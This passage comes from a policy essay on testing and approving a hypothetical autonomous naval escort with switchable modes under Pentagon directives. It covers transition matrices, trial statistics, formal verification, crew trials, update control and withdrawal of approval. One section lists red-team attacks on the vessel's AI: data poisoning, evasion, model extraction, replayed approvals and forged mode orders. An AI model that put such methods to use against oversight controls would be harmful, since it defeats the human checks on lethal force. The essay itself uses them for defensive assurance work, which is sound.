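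The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The duty to test is in a separate section of the directive and still applies. The directive sets no end date for a waiver, so an urgent exception could become permanent. A waiver for strike mode should expire, as the mode's lease does, but after months rather than minutes.

It is hard to judge how strict the reviews are in practice. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* says the department has shared little about how it applies the directive and which weapons have gone through review.

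### Operating states and the matrix

The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", which can include more than the mode. If the designers count the link as part of the status, the escort in defend mode is in one state with a working link and another with no link. The state transition matrix describes which states the system can move to from each state.

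Operational tests put the weapon in realistic conditions with the people who will use it. If something changes after the first round of these tests, testers must identify any new operating states. Each new or revised state then needs additional tests tailored to it, and a change to the matrix "may require" new operational tests of the whole system.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees such tests for the Pentagon, decides how these rules apply. Suppose the navy lets the escort switch directly from observe mode to strike mode, which the matrix used to forbid. The vessel can now go from watching to attacking without passing through a mode in which people examine its proposed targets, even though the modes themselves haven't changed. The director could order new tests of the whole vessel or decide that a few extra trials are enough.

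### Counting the switches

Each of the 20 possible switches between the escort's modes can happen with a good link, a weak link or no link, which makes 60 cases. When two suppliers each provide a full set of modules, there are 120 cases, even if the vessel never changes supplier during a mission.

Changing supplier adds many more switches to test. Five modes from each of two suppliers make ten combinations of mode and module, and the vessel could switch from each combination to any of the other nine. That makes 90 switches, or 270 cases if each is tested under three link conditions.

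Forbidding switches that the vessel does not need is the cheapest way to reduce the number. In the following matrix, the vessel can enter and leave strike mode only through track-and-propose mode, and must also leave defend mode that way:

| From | To transit | To observe | To track and propose | To defend | To strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transit | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Observe | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | No |
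| Track and propose | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Defend | No | No | Yes | – | No |
| Strike | No | No | Yes | No | – |

Twelve switches remain. With no link, the vessel can make only the eight that it may start by itself: three towards transit, three into defend mode in response to events the commander listed beforehand, and one each out of defend and strike modes. The total falls from 60 cases to 32 (12 + 12 + 8).

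With two suppliers, the number of cases doubles to 64. If the vessel can swap suppliers' modules only in transit mode and with a good link, that adds two cases, one for each direction, for a total of 66 instead of 270. The YFQ-44A's in-flight software swap took place at a similarly quiet point, after the first program had finished its tests.

The forbidden switches still need a test, but a simple one, because the selector only has to reject them. A drawback of the matrix is the delay when a vessel in strike mode suddenly needs defend mode, because it has to make two switches. That delay is acceptable for a vessel hunting away from its convoy.

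### What 300 successful trials can show

Suppose testers try one mode switch 300 times and it never fails. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>, which is about 5% when *p* = 1%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, but they cannot rule out a rate of 0.5%.

A 1% failure rate is still worrying in a large fleet. The navy of 200 escorts described earlier would make 2,000 switches a day, of which about 20 could fail. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one switch in 1,000 fails, the testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one of the original trials fails, they need about 475 trials in total, with no other failures, to support the 1% limit.

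Testing each of 32 cases 300 times requires 9,600 trials. If each trial took 20 minutes at sea, they would take 3,200 hours, or more than four months without a break. Most trials therefore have to be simulated, and the trials at sea should check whether the simulation is accurate.

The trials also have to vary, because repeating one scenario 300 times with software that always responds identically gives no more evidence than running it once. Even varied trials support the 1% limit only for conditions like those tested, and an enemy will look for conditions the testers did not try.

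### Tests from logic to launcher

The cheapest tests should come first, because a fault in the switching rules could make months of later trials worthless.

Formal checking can cover every case in the switching logic. Suppose the selector's state consists of five modes, three link conditions, a lease that is running or not, zero to two approvals for strike, and a missile that still needs guidance or doesn't. That makes 180 combinations, and a computer can follow every possible path between them. It can confirm that no path enters strike mode without two approvals, and that on every path out of strike, any missile that still needs guidance keeps getting it. The proof covers only the rules as the designers wrote them, so it does not protect against software that fails to follow those rules or a radar that reports a ferry as a warship.

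For later stages, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled systems. It names three techniques that suit simulation well:

- *Combinatorial testing* covers interactions between conditions systematically. Ten conditions with three settings each, such as fog, traffic and link quality, make 59,049 combinations, but fewer than 20 well-chosen runs can include every pair of settings. A fault that needs three particular settings at once may still escape.
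- *Differential testing* gives the same input to similar programs and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault. Two suppliers' strike modules could process the same recordings of a ferry route, and people could examine every ship on which they differ. Ships that both modules misclassify in the same way would go unnoticed.
- *Fuzz testing* sends random and unexpected input. For the selector, that could include requests out of order, duplicate approvals and half-complete messages.

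The manual also requires test data that the developers have never seen, including examples unlike the training data. For the escort, this data should include waters and fishing fleets that were absent from training. Under the manual, testers must account for the fact that training twice on the same data can produce different models, so the navy should approve a particular model file and not just a product name. Evaluators must also consider how compressing a model to fit other hardware affects it. A strike module that passed on a large computer ashore therefore needs testing in the compressed form that the vessel carries.

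Each model needs its own evaluation, and so does the combined outcome of several models. Two modules could pass their separate evaluations and still fail when used together, for example if the observing module labels a contact "warship" and the strike module gives that label too much weight.

Trials with crews come next. They address the manual's questions about how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it performs outside its expected range, and whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. The drills described earlier can provide this data if testers record the results instead of using the drills only for training.

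Then a separate team attacks the vessel. The manual requires live-fire testing to include data poisoning, which corrupts the data that a model learns from, and evasion, which deceives the finished model, for example with a pattern painted on a hull. Testing must also include attempts to learn secrets by questioning a model or extracting information from it. For a vessel with switchable modes, the team should also attack the switching. It could replay an old approval, use a stolen token, or forge an order to leave defend mode just before a simulated missile arrives. Jamming tests should cover both losing and regaining permission.

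The last tests check that the gate blocks forbidden actions. Testers replace the behaviour module with a hostile program that requests every action in every mode. With no missile loaded, they measure the signal at the launcher's connector, because a message on the operator's screen that the gate blocked the shot is not sufficient evidence.

Eleven of the permission table's 40 cells are "blocked". Eight are in transit and observe modes, where the gate must refuse regardless of the target, so testers can check them conclusively. The other three depend partly on recognising the target, which the gate cannot do alone. For these, testers should have the hostile program mislabel contacts and measure how often the independent evidence reveals the false label.

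The manual does not cover reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, or generative AI, which includes large language models. The department intends to extend the manual when test procedures for these methods mature. The directive's general duty to test still applies, but a navy that used one language model for both observe and strike modes would have the least detailed guidance, even though that design needs it most.

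More guidance may exist, because the White House, under Memorandum 11, gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until early October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. The memorandum allows classified versions, so outsiders may never see some of them.

### Does retesting defeat the purpose of exchangeable modules?

A navy buys exchangeable modules so it can replace one quickly when an enemy changes its decoys or a supplier improves its model. If each replacement requires 9,600 trials and four months at sea, the new module could be out of date before it enters service. Suppliers and commanders can reasonably argue that full retesting after every replacement would remove the main benefit of the design.

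After each exchange, the directive requires tests tailored to the system's revised state and leaves tests of the whole system to the director's judgment. It also requires tests to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a system's autonomy software on new data, so it was evidently written with frequent updates in mind.

As with run-time assurance, much of the earlier evidence remains valid if the gate and selector are separate from the modules. A new strike module does not affect the formal proof about the two approvals or the tests at the launcher's connector. The navy needs to repeat the recognition tests, the crews' predictions and the switches that involve strike mode. The restricted matrix has five such switching cases, two into strike mode (with a good or weak link) and three out of it. At 300 simulated trials each, that makes 1,500 instead of 9,600.

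This saving depends on the modes being separate in practice. If all five use one base model, a change to that model could affect any of them, so the navy should retest everything. The objection to full retesting is therefore weaker for shared models than for designs that isolate their modules. Shared models seem cheaper partly because their price leaves out the cost of this retesting.

A practical rule would require tests of the whole vessel after any change to the matrix, the gate, the permission table or a shared base model. Other changes would need only tests of the affected modes and switches. The navy should still retest everything once a year, because many small updates can together change the vessel's behaviour in ways that no earlier test covered.

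A new module may also need another senior review if its algorithms differ "substantially" from the approved version and fall outside what the officials approved. The directive does not specify how large a difference is substantial. Officials could reduce this uncertainty by approving a defined range of modules, such as any strike module that looks for the same class of warship in the same waters and passes a specified set of tests. That would make swapping modules faster, but the quality of the tests would matter more.

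Recent policy for drone defences favours reusing earlier results. Under a memorandum described in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the armed services are not to repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The memorandum also allows interim or time-bound approvals when tests show that the risk is low or manageable. Reusing results is sensible for identical equipment, but a new trained model is a different configuration, and officials often cannot know whether it creates a new risk until someone tests it.

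The Pentagon's leaders for autonomous warfare also want to learn from use. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes their October 2026 letter, in which they promise that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that they will use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which ones to expand. Combat is good evidence of whether a weapon is useful, but a poor way to find rare failures. A vessel whose strike module attacks one in every hundred ferries it encounters could fight ten successful battles without attacking any, because few ferries were nearby.

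### Updates, records and withdrawn approval

The vessel should load only modules whose digital signature matches an approved file. Different people should approve and install each update, and the previous version should stay available. The manual requires test organisations to support monitoring of fielded systems, including the ability to return to "prior versions or safer modes" if performance becomes a problem. They must also enable timely detection of data drift, a gradual change in what the sensors encounter, such as new types of fishing boat.

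Some of this record-keeping is now standard for software that programmers write with AI. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. It also requires human review and approval of AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, so if a programmer used AI to edit the escort's gate, a person would have to check the edit.

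Rules about monitoring do not guarantee that anyone does it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published answers from officials on ten military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, a team that does not know whether anyone will monitor its system has not planned how it will notice a failure.

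The log also lets the navy check whether its tests were accurate. If trials supported a failure rate below 1%, 500 switches at sea should produce five failures or fewer on average. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of twelve or more failures would be about one in 200, so the navy should respond to such a result by investigating the tests as well as the vessel.

Some events should end an approval immediately. These include a shot the gate should have blocked, an unapproved module on board, and an attack on a ship that was not a lawful target. The navy should then withdraw strike mode from every escort with the same module, since all of them may have the same fault. A single safety officer outside the programme should be able to do this without waiting for the officials who gave the approval.

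Withdrawing defend mode can lead to deaths, so if the mode has a fault, the navy should usually first return to the previous version or a narrower list of targets. If neither is safe, the convoy should stay out of dangerous water until the navy has fixed the fault or found another escort.

### The overdue revision of the directive

On 5 June 2026, the White House ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09, which was due by 3 September. No revised text was public as of 4 December, so the public cannot tell whether the rules on senior review, waivers or operating states have changed.

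A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rushed revision. He requested information about safeguards in case the update accelerated fielding, compressed testing or reduced human judgment over force. His six questions, which he wanted answered by 26 June, covered:

- how the new text would prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire that results from an AI system's targeting recommendations
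- whether the department had assessed if adversaries wanted to use autonomous weapons incidents to undermine American access to allied territory
- how it would balance rapid adoption against the danger that an enemy could manipulate a weapon into causing such an incident
- what protected civilians in host countries
- whether, and how often, the department briefed allies about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory
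- which staff and resources it had for preventing and responding to civilian harm

The question about manipulation is especially relevant to switchable modes, because an enemy who wanted the escort to sink a neutral ferry might find it easier to trigger the wrong mode than to take over the weapon. Gallego did not ask about tests of mode changes, but the revision could easily weaken those tests by removing the sentence about the matrix. It could also strengthen them by changing "may require" to "will require" for any new route into a mode that uses force without approval.

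Other changes could affect who does the testing. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the department wants a new command for uncrewed weapons to begin operating by 1 October 2027. None of the deadlines in her report concerns the directive. The Senate committee's defence bill would create a similar command with its own operational test authority, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Testers inside the command would know the weapons well, but their commander would be under pressure to field them quickly, so an outside office should keep the power to reject the results.

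### An acceptance checklist

The manual calls for measures such as accuracy and recall (the share of real targets that a model finds) and leaves each programme to set its own requirements. The criteria below are examples, and a navy would have to adjust them to its vessel and waters.

| Item | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| Approval | Written approval or a recorded exemption covers every mode, and any waiver has an end date |
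| Switching logic | A formal check finds no path into strike without two approvals, and a path to a fallback mode from every state |
| Allowed switches | No failures in 300 varied simulated trials of each of the 32 cases, and trials at sea agree with the simulation |
| Forbidden switches | The selector refuses all 28 remaining cases, including after a restart |
| Blocked actions | A hostile module produces no signal at the launcher in transit or observe mode |
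| Target recognition | The strike module attacks none of 300 varied civilian ships in data its developers have never seen |
| Crew | Every crew notices an unannounced mode change within 10 seconds and correctly predicts what the vessel will do next |
| Attacks on credentials | The selector accepts no forged, replayed or expired order |
| Link and sensor failures | The gate removes the affected permissions within one second, and brief recoveries do not restore them |
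| Records | An outside reviewer can reconstruct ten randomly chosen switches from the log, including who approved them and which module ran |
| Updates | The vessel rejects an unsigned module and can return to the previous version within an hour |

A good average should not make up for a failed test. If the vessel passes everything except target recognition for strike mode, the navy can remove the strike module and accept the other four modes, but it should not accept strike mode even if the selector and the crew did well. A failure of the gate is more serious because every mode depends on it, so the vessel should stay in port with its launcher disconnected until the gate passes.
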